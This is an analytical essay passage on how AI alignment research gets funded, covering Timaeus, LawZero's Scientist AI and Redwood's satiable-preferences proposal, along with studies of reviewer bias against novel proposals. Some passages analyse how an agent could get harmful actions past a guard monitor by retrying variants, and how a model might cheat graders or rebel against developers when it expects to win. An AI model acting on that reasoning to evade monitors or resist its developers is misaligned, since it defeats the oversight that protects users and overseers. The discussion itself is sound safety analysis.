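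The manager argued that Coefficient Giving should recruit more grantmakers because it had too few people to spend the money available. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. With one fewer hire, most of that money would usually go unspent for another year.

One commenter, who had sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe and named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes on temporary evaluators, who spend a month or two directing millions of dollars, often to groups like these. Coefficient Giving could do the same if that works, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund ought to stop if it doesn't.

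The manager gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. It might want to depend less on Coefficient Giving. Its extra plans might be useful but fall below the funder's standard. The funder's staff might have looked at it recently or have it in a queue. The manager also said that answering applications takes relatively little time, while finding a founder for a project that doesn't exist yet takes a lot.

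That is a fairly good answer about the five organisations, all well known and most of them already funded by Coefficient Giving. It explains less convincingly why staff must turn from reviewing applications to recruiting founders. The manager says recruiting founders takes far more staff time per dollar, so the shift makes the shortage of grantmakers worse.

It may still be the right choice, because reading more applications won't help if nobody competent applies to do something important. But the staff have to be right about which work is important and how good the applications were, and outsiders can't check either. An unusual proposal that doesn't match any gap on the staff's list could easily look like a poor application.

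Another commenter wanted Coefficient Giving to tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of these reasons applied to each organisation. This would stop evaluators from wasting time on a group that had just received a large grant.

### Funding by nomination

Coefficient Giving also funds other organisations to make grants. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, it gave $12 million to a grantmaking programme at FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* explains that the programme could consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it had limited capacity to evaluate people. FAR.AI planned to add public calls later.

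It listed four grants, all to university researchers. Nicholas Tomlin of Berkeley was to study how to explain the decisions of AI systems that play chess or Go better than any person. The other three were for research on attacking AI systems or making them harder to attack. The group with the most favourites in Open Philanthropy's call covered the same broad subject.

Nomination saves a lot of work, because an expert who has followed someone's research for years may know more about it than a grantmaker could learn in a week. If the experts have varied tastes, they may nominate people a cautious panel would reject. But a researcher none of them knows can't get in by writing a better proposal, and won't appear in any count of refusals.

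### An idea that no official has thought of

The four procedures differ a good deal in what they ask of someone whose idea is new to the funder.

| Procedure | How the idea can reach the funder | Where it is most likely to be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call | Anyone sends 300 words | Staff give priority to listed areas or can't assess the idea |
| The Alignment Project | Anyone eligible sends a short proposal | A sponsor rejects it before the independent panel meets |
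| Coefficient Giving's search for founders | Staff come across it or an adviser suggests it | Nobody mentions it to the staff |
| FAR.AI's programme | An expert nominates the researcher | No nominator knows the researcher |

Of the four, the Alignment Project was probably the most favourable to new ideas. It required originality, accepted theory on equal terms and welcomed proposals outside its list. Its weak point was the fast early screening, which a funder could fix fairly easily. For example, UK AISI could have sent the panel twenty random rejected applications. If the panel wanted to fund several of them, the sponsors were probably missing good ideas.

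Recruiting founders is the least favourable to such an idea, because it depends on what the staff already know and whom they ask. Coefficient Giving's choice of staff therefore matters a great deal. The manager had named four people hired early in their careers as evidence that newcomers could do the job, and a commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Another commenter specialised in increasing human intelligence, which some leaders in AI safety consider an important way to reduce the risk from AI. Before applying to be a grantmaker, this commenter had messaged a couple of people to ask whether it was worth applying, and had heard nothing back.

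## Unusual agendas that did find money: Timaeus, Scientist AI and satiable preferences

Some people have raised money for ideas that were new to funders. Timaeus, a research group that applies a little-known branch of mathematics to neural networks, began with small grants from individual experts in 2023. Three years later it merged into an organisation with a $160 million grant. LawZero raised about $30 million to build an AI system that explains and predicts but doesn't act. Redwood Research, an established safety non-profit, has proposed giving AI systems the things they want that are easy to provide, so that they have less reason to resist their developers. The last two ideas are related to the satisficer and the aspiration-based agent, because neither depends on an agent that always wants more.

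### What Timaeus studies

Ordinary statistical theory assumes that changing a model's parameters changes its behaviour. Neural networks break this assumption because they can often compute the same thing with many different weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Singular learning theory does not make this assumption. AXRP's *31* (2024), an interview with the mathematician Daniel Murfet, describes it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep networks.

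The theory's main measure is the local learning coefficient, λ. Roughly, it describes how far the weights can change before the model behaves differently. Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, whose best value is zero. If the error grows as *w*², the range of weights with an error below a small tolerance ε has a width proportional to ε^(1/2). If the error grows as *w*⁴, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), so the range shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens. In each case, λ is the exponent of ε. A lower λ means that more values of the weights do nearly as well as the best one, which makes the solution simpler in the theory's sense.

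According to the theory, a Bayesian learner with *n* examples prefers the kind of solution with the lowest value of approximately

*nL* + λ log *n*,

where *L* is the average error per example. Suppose a complicated solution has a λ that is 10 higher than a simple one's, but an error that is 0.01 lower. The simple solution wins until 0.01*n* exceeds 10 log *n*, which happens at about 9,100 examples. The learner should then switch to the complicated one. Murfet and others proposed looking for such switches, or phase transitions, while a network trains, and called this "developmental interpretability". They hoped to understand a network's inner structure by watching it form.

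### One person who could say yes

In July 2023 Jesse Hoogland, a former physicist, asked for money to spend six months finding out whether the idea was viable. According to the proposal on Manifund, the team had no other funding yet but had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Lightspeed programme.

Manifund gives experts, called regrantors, budgets to spend as they see fit. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025) puts these budgets at $50,000 to $400,000. A regrantor can approve a grant alone, and Manifund (2025) says the money can arrive in less than a week. The regrantor explains the decision publicly.

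Hoogland's main backer was Evan Hubinger, who had evaluated grants for the LTFF and mentored Hoogland at MATS. Another regrantor, Rachel Weinberg, had offered to add 10 per cent to other people's grants, and Hubinger took up the offer. Manifund reported a first grant of $112,000. Contributions from two more regrantors brought the total to $143,200.

One of the two was Ryan Kidd of MATS, who gave $20,000 from a $50,000 budget. Kidd had read several of the team's posts and watched several talks, but didn't "entirely grasp the research direction". Kidd had been impressed by Hoogland at MATS and by Murfet at a conference, noted that Hubinger and other researchers endorsed them, and thought the field needed a way in for physicists and mathematicians. The team also needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund seemed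 to Kidd more reluctant, or at least slower, to fund the project.

Regranting meant that applicants didn't have to persuade a committee, but they still needed to know somebody. Hoogland applied through an open call that strangers could also use, but Hubinger would not have known a stranger with the same plan first-hand, and the stranger would have lacked the endorsement that reassured Kidd.

Hoogland told Richardson that the public comments also helped other funders trust the work by showing who was backing it and why, and was "pretty sure" that this played a significant role in later grants. A published endorsement can sway other funders, as a published refusal can. If a later evaluator partly trusted Kidd, who partly trusted Hubinger, then their three endorsements amounted to fewer than three independent assessments of the mathematics.

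Kidd had the same difficulty with PIBBSS, giving it $25,000 while admitting to not knowing how to evaluate its more speculative research. Kidd also worried that PIBBSS was moving from odd ideas towards mainstream interpretability, which might bring in more money, and urged it to "embrace the weird". Funders can make a field more uniform without rejecting anyone if researchers guess what will get funded and change their plans before applying.

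### From $143,200 to a share of $160 million

The Survival and Flourishing Fund made a grant within months of the first one. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) puts it at $455,000, while Richardson says $500,000. The main sums with known dates are below.

| When | Who paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 |
| Late 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $455,000 or $500,000 |
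| From 2024 | Donors to a second appeal on Manifund | $80,680 |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | About $2 million |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $276,000, of which $206,000 was a pledge to match other donations |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to the merged organisation | Up to $160 million |

Progress was less smooth than the table suggests. The second appeal, Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, raised 12 per cent of its $670,000 target. In a comment there, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI praised the team's work but had not had time to evaluate the research in depth. Gleave was also somewhat sceptical, having seen other elegant approximations of neural networks explain little, but expected the team to notice and move on if this one was a dead end. (Gleave disclosed advising Timaeus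 informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's shared office.) So two of the experts who publicly supported Timaeus did so because they trusted the team, while saying that they couldn't fully judge its central theory.

Open Philanthropy's reason had more to do with the research itself. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) says that Timaeus wanted to understand how training data and a network's design determine the way a model generalises, which could be valuable for alignment. Open Philanthropy's call for proposals that year included the theory of inductive biases, which covers much the same question. By then, the biggest funder was asking for research that matched an idea largely unexplored in 2023.

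In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new non-profit whose founders also include Geoffrey Irving, the UK AI Security Institute's chief scientist, and members of the institute's alignment team. That team had run the Alignment Project, and the institute had funded some of Timaeus's work. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on hiring and the group's computing needs. The grant is Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety to date, and the process took six weeks from the first conversation.

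Manifund treats its early support as an investment. It credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. On that basis the first $143,000 is now worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for all its regranting up to then. Counting only the $108 million that is certain lowers the return to 36-fold and the value of the first grant to just under $5.2 million. The 20 per cent is also a guess, though Manifund considers it conservative.

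A bigger problem is that this calculation measures how much later funders liked Timaeus. If those funders share a blind spot, a high return shows only that the first backers predicted what they would like. Richardson also thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding without the first grant, so that grant may mainly have paid for several months of extra research.

### What the money produced

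Timaeus produced results that others could check. According to a Timaeus progress report, it was unclear early on whether anyone could estimate the theory's main quantities in networks of a useful size. By mid-2024 researchers had done so for models with hundreds of millions of parameters, and Timaeus later overcame the engineering obstacles for models with billions. In some stages of training, the learning coefficient fell substantially while the error hardly changed, so the coefficient revealed a reorganisation that the error had not shown. In *38.2*, Filan (2024) interviewed Hoogland about using a refined version of the coefficient to find a previously unknown circuit in a language model.

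The mathematics still has critics. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that the theory's predictions become exact with unlimited data, but argues that networks have so many parameters that the errors could be enormous for any realistic amount of data, perhaps growing exponentially with the number of parameters. Timaeus's experiments show that the coefficient can be informative anyway, but not that the formula behind it is accurate for large models.

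Direct benefits for safety are harder to find. The second appeal had proposed four projects, and Hoogland reported on them in August 2026. Timaeus never published its work on a new kind of test for models, though some of the ideas went into a later paper. It did not build a planned detector for hidden "backdoor" behaviour, but other researchers completed a similar project with a closely related method. The third project, on training's bias towards simple solutions, led to a position paper and to research that appeared at a major conference in 2026. Timaeus dropped the fourth, on a way of getting round models' safety training. These results are respectable for an appeal that raised an eighth of its target, but they aren't yet evidence that the approach makes AI systems safer. Resolution itself says that no theory-focused non-profit has yet affected how companies train their most advanced models.

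Resolution might also help other unusual agendas find support. It argues that safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", and it plans to give each research director a lot of freedom. It has a small budget for grants to outsiders and invites people to suggest areas it has missed. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announces work on concepts, trust and game theory, and recommends the essay *Embedded Agency* as the best explanation of the motives behind that work. Coefficient Giving is funding the research even though the announcement says it is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon.

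### Scientist AI: a system without goals

LawZero is a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025. It wants to build "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate probabilities. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) describes it as having neither memory nor goals. Companies could also use it to guard ordinary AI agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action is harmful and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

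Such a guard can use probabilities to account for unlikely explanations. If three theories fit the evidence about an action, the first might have a probability of 70 per cent and imply no harm. The second, at 20 per cent, might imply a 1 per cent chance of harm, and the third, at 10 per cent, a 50 per cent chance. The overall probability of harm would then be 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.052, or 5.2 per cent. A guard with a 1 per cent threshold would block the action, whereas one that considered only the most likely theory would allow it.

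Scientist AI is similar to non-maximising designs such as quantilizers and aspiration-based agents. Those agents still act but search less hard for the best action, whereas Scientist AI isn't meant to pursue anything, so it has no score to push to extremes. Its threshold also resembles a satisficer's, since any action that seems safe enough may pass.

The agent behind the guard may still be a maximiser. If the guard misses 1 per cent of harmful actions and the agent can try 100 variants of a harmful action, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, assuming that the misses are independent. This is Goodhart's law again, with the guard's estimate as the flawed measure. A lower threshold or a limit on repeated attempts would help, but would also block more harmless actions.

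The main technical objection to the approach is that prediction is hard to separate from action. A person or a short program can ask a good predictor which step is most likely to achieve a goal, take that step, report what happened and ask again. Together they make an agent, although the predictor has no goal of its own. Developers have a commercial reason to build such agents, because they are more useful than systems that only answer questions.

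A defender can reply that a guard doesn't need such a loop, because it only has to judge actions that another system proposes, and without memory it can't carry a plan of its own from one question to the next. That reasonably answers the fear that the guard itself would scheme, but a company could still build an agent out of the same predictor. Preventing that would take rules about who may use the system and how.

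### How much did Bengio's name matter?

LawZero launched with nearly $30 million and 15 researchers. *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) lists Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among the donors. Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months. In August 2025, a grant of undisclosed size from the Gates Foundation helped bring the total to more than $35 million. LawZero said its work could also help with scientific research and drug discovery.

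LawZero's launch money was about 200 times what Timaeus received from its first backers, and Yoshua Bengio's standing must explain much of the difference. His website lists the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, and describes him as the most-cited living scientist in any field. A donor can reasonably treat his standing as evidence, because he helped invent the technology in question and can recruit people an unknown founder couldn't. But it's better evidence that LawZero will do competent research than that a system without goals will be both useful and safe.

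Open Philanthropy backed LawZero in the same year that its call for proposals set a high bar for "moonshots", which would seem to include Scientist AI. SatisfIA, which also aimed to develop a new kind of system, one with no objective to maximise, reported having almost no funding. The contrast is consistent with donors funding a famous name, but the projects also differ in staff and in how easily companies could use the results.

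The idea probably suited its donors too. Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute had worried about powerful AI agents for years, so a system that isn't an agent was much less unorthodox to them than it would be to a company that sells agents.

Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that Bengio's new research has since made him more optimistic about AI's risks "by a big margin". His opinion deserves some weight, but he is also the project's founder. It would be more persuasive to measure the share of harmful actions the guard catches when a capable agent is trying to get past it, and the share of harmless actions it blocks by mistake.

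### Giving AI systems what they cheaply want

The third idea starts from existing models. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that training may leave a model with unintended preferences that are very easy to satisfy. A model might want a high score from whatever grades its work, and if it can get one only by cheating, it has a reason to cheat. The proposal is to give the model nearly the full score however well it performs, as long as nobody catches it undermining its developers, and to add a small bonus for good work.

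The proposal's analogy is hunger. People who have eaten enough don't steal food, and they can think about other things. Likewise, a model whose want is satisfied may put more effort into helping, especially on safety research that people find hard to check.

Developers would set the payment at a sum that the model values as much as a 99 per cent chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wants most. Rebelling would then make sense for the model only if its chance of success were higher than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will pay. If it is 90 per cent confident, that threshold is about 89 per cent. This approach differs from aspiration-based agents, which get their limited goal from a rule that somebody wrote, because developers look for a limited want in a trained model and satisfy it.

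A model like this may still be a maximiser, though, like the agent with a capped paperclip score. It would still rebel if it were almost sure of winning. Redwood accepts that the method would stop working for systems vastly more powerful than people. The method could also backfire if a model has ambitious preferences as well as easily satisfied ones, because satisfying the easy ones leaves the ambitious ones to determine its behaviour.

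The evidence so far is slight. In two informal trials, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, generally denied having such wants. It reluctantly chose a donation to charity in one trial and rejected both options in the other. One published prompt was faulty because the guaranteed donation it offered was at least as good as the gamble. Better experiments would be fairly cheap, since they need only an existing model and a small budget for payments.

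This case is more informative about readers than about funders, because a researcher at an established group can develop an idea without first winning a separate grant for it, unlike in the other two cases. Redwood's post thanks more than a dozen people for comments, including Oliver Habryka and Redwood's head, Buck Shlegeris, and describes their disagreement about whether satisfied models would become lazy. SatisfIA's forum posts drew few comments. An idea about limited wants can evidently get serious criticism from the field's insiders, at least if one of them proposes it and it applies to models that people use today.

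### What helped

| | Timaeus | Scientist AI | Satiable preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation at the start | A young founder with respected endorsers | One of the world's best-known scientists | An established research group |
| Fit with current models | Studies ordinary neural networks | A new kind of system that could guard existing agents | Applies to existing models with small changes |
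| Early results that others can measure | Training stages in small networks, within months | Donors paid before the system existed | Two informal trials |
| First backer | One expert gave most of a small grant | Several large donors at once | No separate grant needed to begin |

A backer willing to act alone mattered most to Timaeus, which had neither a famous founder nor an institution behind it. Bengio and Redwood didn't need such a backer. Early results also seem to have mattered more when the founder was less well known. Timaeus had to show within six months that its idea was viable, whereas Bengio's LawZero raised 18 months of funding before it had built its system.

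All three agendas can produce findings about the neural networks that companies already use, which may be their biggest advantage over SatisfIA. This also lets sceptical funders find out fairly soon whether they were wrong.

Other theoretical agendas with less connection to current models have also found money. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $258,000 for John Wentworth's research, $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory and $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program. At least for that fund, a connection to current models therefore helps but is not essential.

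### Why three successes can't show what is typical

These three cases show that an unusual agenda can get support, but not how often, since the same three could have been picked whether funders had backed half of such proposals or one in a hundred. They are also a poor guide to why agendas succeed. Many failed applicants may have had a respected endorser and an early result too, in which case neither factor does much to explain who got funded.

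Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that because a few grants achieve most of the good, a few successes can prove a programme's value. That would be sound if the successes were clearly worth more than everything the programme had spent and the failures did no harm beyond the lost money. But this reasoning helps donors judge total returns, not applicants judge their odds. Manifund also chose its examples with hindsight, partly by having Claude rank its past grants.

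Manifund would be a good place to estimate those odds, because it publishes proposals before anyone has funded them. A researcher could take every alignment proposal posted there in 2023, have specialists rate how unusual each one was without knowing whether it was funded, and count how many of the most unusual found at least one backer.

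## What studies of science funding show about reviewers and novel proposals

Nobody seems to have counted how often unusual alignment proposals are funded. Researchers have done similar work in medicine, where funders receive tens of thousands of proposals and databases record the papers and patents that follow. They have found evidence that reviewers recognise good research but undervalue some novel or risky research.

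### Reviewers who worked alone and still marked novelty down

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, turned a real grant competition at an American medical school into an experiment. They recruited 142 of the university's researchers to assess 150 short proposals on diseases of the hormone system. Each reviewer rated the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or what the other reviewers thought.

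A librarian described each proposal with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues then measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a database of 21 million articles. For 689 of the 2,130 scores, they had enough information to adjust for the proposal's topic and presentation and the author's record. After these adjustments, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one (standard error 0.64), a difference of about one standard deviation of all the scores. Most of this effect came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised scores.

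Without the adjustments, the gap shrinks to 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, as Boudreau and colleagues report in a footnote, so it could easily be zero. Novel proposals' raw scores were therefore not noticeably lower, but they were lower than the proposals' other qualities would have predicted. Boudreau and colleagues also could not rule out that very novel ideas are worse bets on average, in which case the reviewers were right.

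If the reviewers were wrong to mark novel proposals down, pressure to conform can't explain the mistake, because they never met. Their shared training might have led them to make the same error, a statistical form of groupthink that adding more reviewers with that training would not correct.

Bringing in outsiders might not help much either. Reviewers whose work was furthest from a proposal scored it about a point higher than those whose work was closest, probably because specialists notice more faults. But Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that distance changed the penalty for novelty. All the reviewers were accomplished medical researchers at one university, though, so the experiment is weak evidence about reviewers from other disciplines.

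### Scores that predict results

The best evidence that reviewers can filter for quality comes from a 2015 analysis by two economists of more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of ways to fund science, reports that grants reviewers scored one standard deviation worse had 15 per cent fewer citations, 19 per cent fewer high-impact papers and 14 per cent fewer follow-up patents.

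The economists compared grants that the same committee had judged in the same year, and controlled for each applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution. The scores still predicted citations, so the committees had learned something from the proposals that a CV didn't show. The scores were best at predicting the most-cited papers, which is evidence against the view that committees reward only safe, mediocre work.

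*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) used the same data but looked only at the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20 per cent. Within this group, scores were a poor guide to productivity. According to *Alternative models*, they carried information in the top 2 per cent and almost none between there and 20 per cent. If one picks a more productive and a less productive grant at random from the whole group, the more productive one has the better score about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The NIH usually draws the line between funding and refusal somewhere between the top 10 and the top 20 per cent, where committees' scores predict productivity little better than chance.

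Both analyses can be right because grants' results vary so much. The average grant in the 2015 data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15 per cent difference is about 44 citations. That difference is clear across 130,000 grants but is little help in choosing between two of them.

Neither analysis could include refused proposals. If a committee gave an excellent idea a low score and nobody else funded it, there were no citations to count.

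### How both explanations can be true

A simple model shows how reviewers can be good judges overall and still treat novel work badly. Suppose that a proposal's score is

*score* = *quality* − *d* × *novel* + *error*,

where *novel* is 1 for the most unusual tenth of proposals and 0 for the rest, and *d* is the number of points that reviewers wrongly take off for novelty. Let quality and error each vary normally with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that novel proposals are exactly as good as the others.

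The correlation between score and quality is 0.71 if *d* = 0 and 0.69 if *d* = 1. A researcher checking whether scores predict quality would barely notice the difference.

The penalty hardly affects the overall correlation because few proposals are novel, but applicants would notice it. If the funder supports every proposal scoring above 1.5, a conventional proposal has a 14.4 per cent chance of being funded, while an equally good novel one has a 3.9 per cent chance under a novelty penalty of *d* = 1. The penalty therefore removes nearly three quarters of the novel proposals that the funder would otherwise have supported.

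A funder's scores can predict success overall and still unfairly penalise heterodox proposals. A funder that discarded its scores because of that penalty would lose useful information about the other 90 per cent of proposals.

### Novelty and risk are different

More recent work studies risk separately from novelty. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied which grants the NIH renewed, using 103,164 funding periods between 1980 and 2015. The overall renewal rate was 45.2 per cent. They measured risk in four ways from the papers each grant had already produced, then compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

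| Sign of risk | Drop in renewal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Papers that disrupt earlier work instead of building on it | 11.1 |
| A mixture of great successes and failures | 9.5 |
| A move away from the researcher's earlier subjects | 6.9 |
| Subjects that few others in the field study | 4.0 |

Among NIH grants, novelty, measured much as in Boudreau and colleagues' study, was associated with higher renewal rates. A plausible reason for the opposite results is that the medical school's reviewers saw only a plan, while an NIH committee considering a renewal can see whether the new idea worked. Timaeus likewise raised much more money once it had results to show.

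These are correlations, and some researchers may not have applied for renewal. But Azoulay and Greenblatt also looked for signs that the penalty for risk was too harsh. If a committee demands more of risky work, the risky grants it renews should do better than the safe ones. Patents did generally cite papers from the renewed risky grants more often, though on one of the four measures this advantage reversed after they adjusted for earlier productivity. A revised abstract adds that the penalty is sharper for new investigators.

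Other studies of reviewers have had similar results. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises studies of European Research Council and Swiss grants that found risky proposals, or applicants with novel work, fared worse. *Peer review* (2022), an experiment with mock reviews, found that a proposal's risks predicted its score more strongly than its strengths did.

### Funding people for longer

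A funder can avoid judging novel plans by choosing researchers and giving them time. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute does this and tolerates early failure. But National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants last three to five years, have more specific aims and end at once if the agency doesn't renew them, according to MIT News.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tracked the work of 73 life scientists, chosen by HHMI between 1993 and 1995, through 2006. It compared them with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes and 92 who held a special NIH grant for very promising projects. The HHMI scientists did better, by a margin that Nintil, a blog that examines research on science, calls "perhaps too good to be true".

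HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, so some of the advantage may come from its skill at choosing talented people. It also funds only a small elite. The study supports giving proven researchers more freedom, but it offers little evidence for giving the same freedom to unknown applicants with strange ideas, whom HHMI probably wouldn't choose.

### When a star dies

Eminent researchers can affect a field without rejecting anyone's grant application. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the subfields of 452 leading life scientists who died early. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published much less in those subfields, while other researchers' output there rose by 8.6 per cent on average, according to the working paper version. These additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and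 many came from people who hadn't worked in the subfield before.

The scientists' deaths presumably did not improve outsiders' ideas, so outsiders with good ideas had probably been staying away. Azoulay and colleagues point to intellectual, social and resource barriers. This is some of the strongest evidence that a field can lose good work without any bad reviews, because people who expect to be unwelcome don't enter it. But the average rise of 8.6 per cent suggests that most of the outsiders' work was getting done anyway.

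### Drawing lots

Some funders have responded to reviewers' limits with partial lotteries. Reviewers first remove proposals below a quality threshold, and the funder then draws at random from the rest. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation among the funders that use such lotteries. It objects that the draw can pick a weaker proposal over a clearly better one.

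The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, which uses a lottery to help choose projects, gives €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years of risky research. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation by the consultancy Technopolis, which worked with the fund. Compared with the fund's ordinary grants, applicants' past citations counted for less and signs of novelty counted for more. The results also varied more widely, and about a quarter of recipients said their projects had missed their original aims. Vingre credits the lottery with changing what gets funded, but the programme also hides applicants' names and asks for risky ideas, and either could have had the same effect.

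A lottery also creates a fair comparison group, since only luck separates winners from losers. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues studied a lottery that the Health Research Council of New Zealand had run since 2013. They followed 88 shortlisted researchers for an average of 3.8 years. A member of the study team told HERC, Oxford's health economics centre, that the results were inconclusive on whether funding affected later output.

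None of the trials discussed here shows that lotteries pick better research, but there is better evidence that they change who wins. The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) suggested that a lottery could make award-holders more diverse in ethnicity and institution. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) reported that a lottery held before peer review in Germany raised women's chance of success by almost a quarter.

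A lottery does not cancel a penalty for novelty either, because a novel proposal must still reach the threshold. If the funder in the model above lowers the threshold from 1.5 to 0 and draws lots among everything that passes, half the conventional proposals and 24 per cent of the novel ones enter the draw. A novel proposal's chance of funding rises from about a quarter of a conventional one's to about a half. But the average quality of the conventional winners falls from about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean to about 0.6. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much more valuable the best novel ideas are, which the model leaves out.

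### Looking for disagreement

A funder could favour proposals that divide its reviewers, rather than averaging their scores. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical proposals and found that they valued disagreement among reviewers more than funding agencies do. Accounting for this preference would change the decision on about 10 per cent of projects near the funding line.

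The S-process and Manifund's regranting already let one enthusiast overrule several sceptics. This protects proposals that split opinion, but novel proposals don't necessarily do that. Reviewers at the medical school disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others. If all reviewers mark a novel idea down by a similar amount, it will have fewer enthusiasts than an equally good conventional idea, so these procedures reduce the disadvantage of novelty but don't remove it.

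### What carries over to alignment

The penalty for unfamiliar plans probably also applies in alignment grantmaking, since it appeared among capable reviewers who had no stake in the result and no contact with each other. Alignment grantmakers think in similar ways and often have less time. But "novel" in these studies mostly means a new combination of keywords, and an unorthodox agenda can be quite old. Quantilizers date from 2015, and a reviewer who has known about them for years isn't confused by their novelty. Azoulay and Greenblatt's measure of subjects that few others study is closer to what makes an agenda unorthodox, and it had the smallest penalty of the four.

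The experiment was anonymous, but in a field as small as AI alignment, reviewers often know the applicants or can guess who they are. An earlier study of NIH committees by the economist Danielle Li, which Boudreau and colleagues discuss, is therefore more relevant. Applicants who cited committee members were more likely to win grants, but the committees' decisions about them also matched the quality of the research more closely. Reviewers seem to favour applicants they know, but also to be better informed about their work. Both could easily be true of the LTFF's grants to people its managers knew well, and banning such grants would remove the favouritism but also lose the managers' knowledge.

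The NIH findings don't show that alignment funders choose well, and it is much harder to find out whether these funders' judgements predict success. If results varied as much as in the NIH data, a researcher would need about 1,400 grants in each of two groups for a 15 per cent difference in average citations to be twice its standard error. The LTFF made little more than 820 grants in total. Citations are also a poor measure of whether research makes AI safer, and most of the people who would cite an alignment paper belong to the community whose judgement is in question.

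Barriers like those around star scientists seem likely in alignment, where some senior researchers also advise funders or allocate money themselves. The size of the effect in the life sciences can't be used to estimate its size in alignment, though, because life-science subfields sit among established disciplines with many other sources of funding.

A lottery makes sense only where more proposals pass the threshold than the funder can afford. The LTFF tried to raise enough to fund everything above its bar, and Coefficient Giving says it is short of staff, not money. A lottery would have suited the UK's Alignment Project better, since it received more than 800 applications and made 60 grants. If it had drawn lots among the proposals just below its funding line, researchers could later have compared the winners fairly with the losers, although New Zealand's experience suggests that a few dozen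 projects would have been too few to show much.

Azoulay and Greenblatt's check on whether a penalty on novelty is too harsh may be the most useful idea to borrow, because it needs only a list of grants, not the refusals, which funders keep private. If a funder's unusual grants turn out clearly better than its ordinary ones, it has probably been holding unusual proposals to too high a standard. A few enormous successes could distort the averages, and someone would still have to decide what counts as success, preferably without knowing which grants the funder had considered strange.
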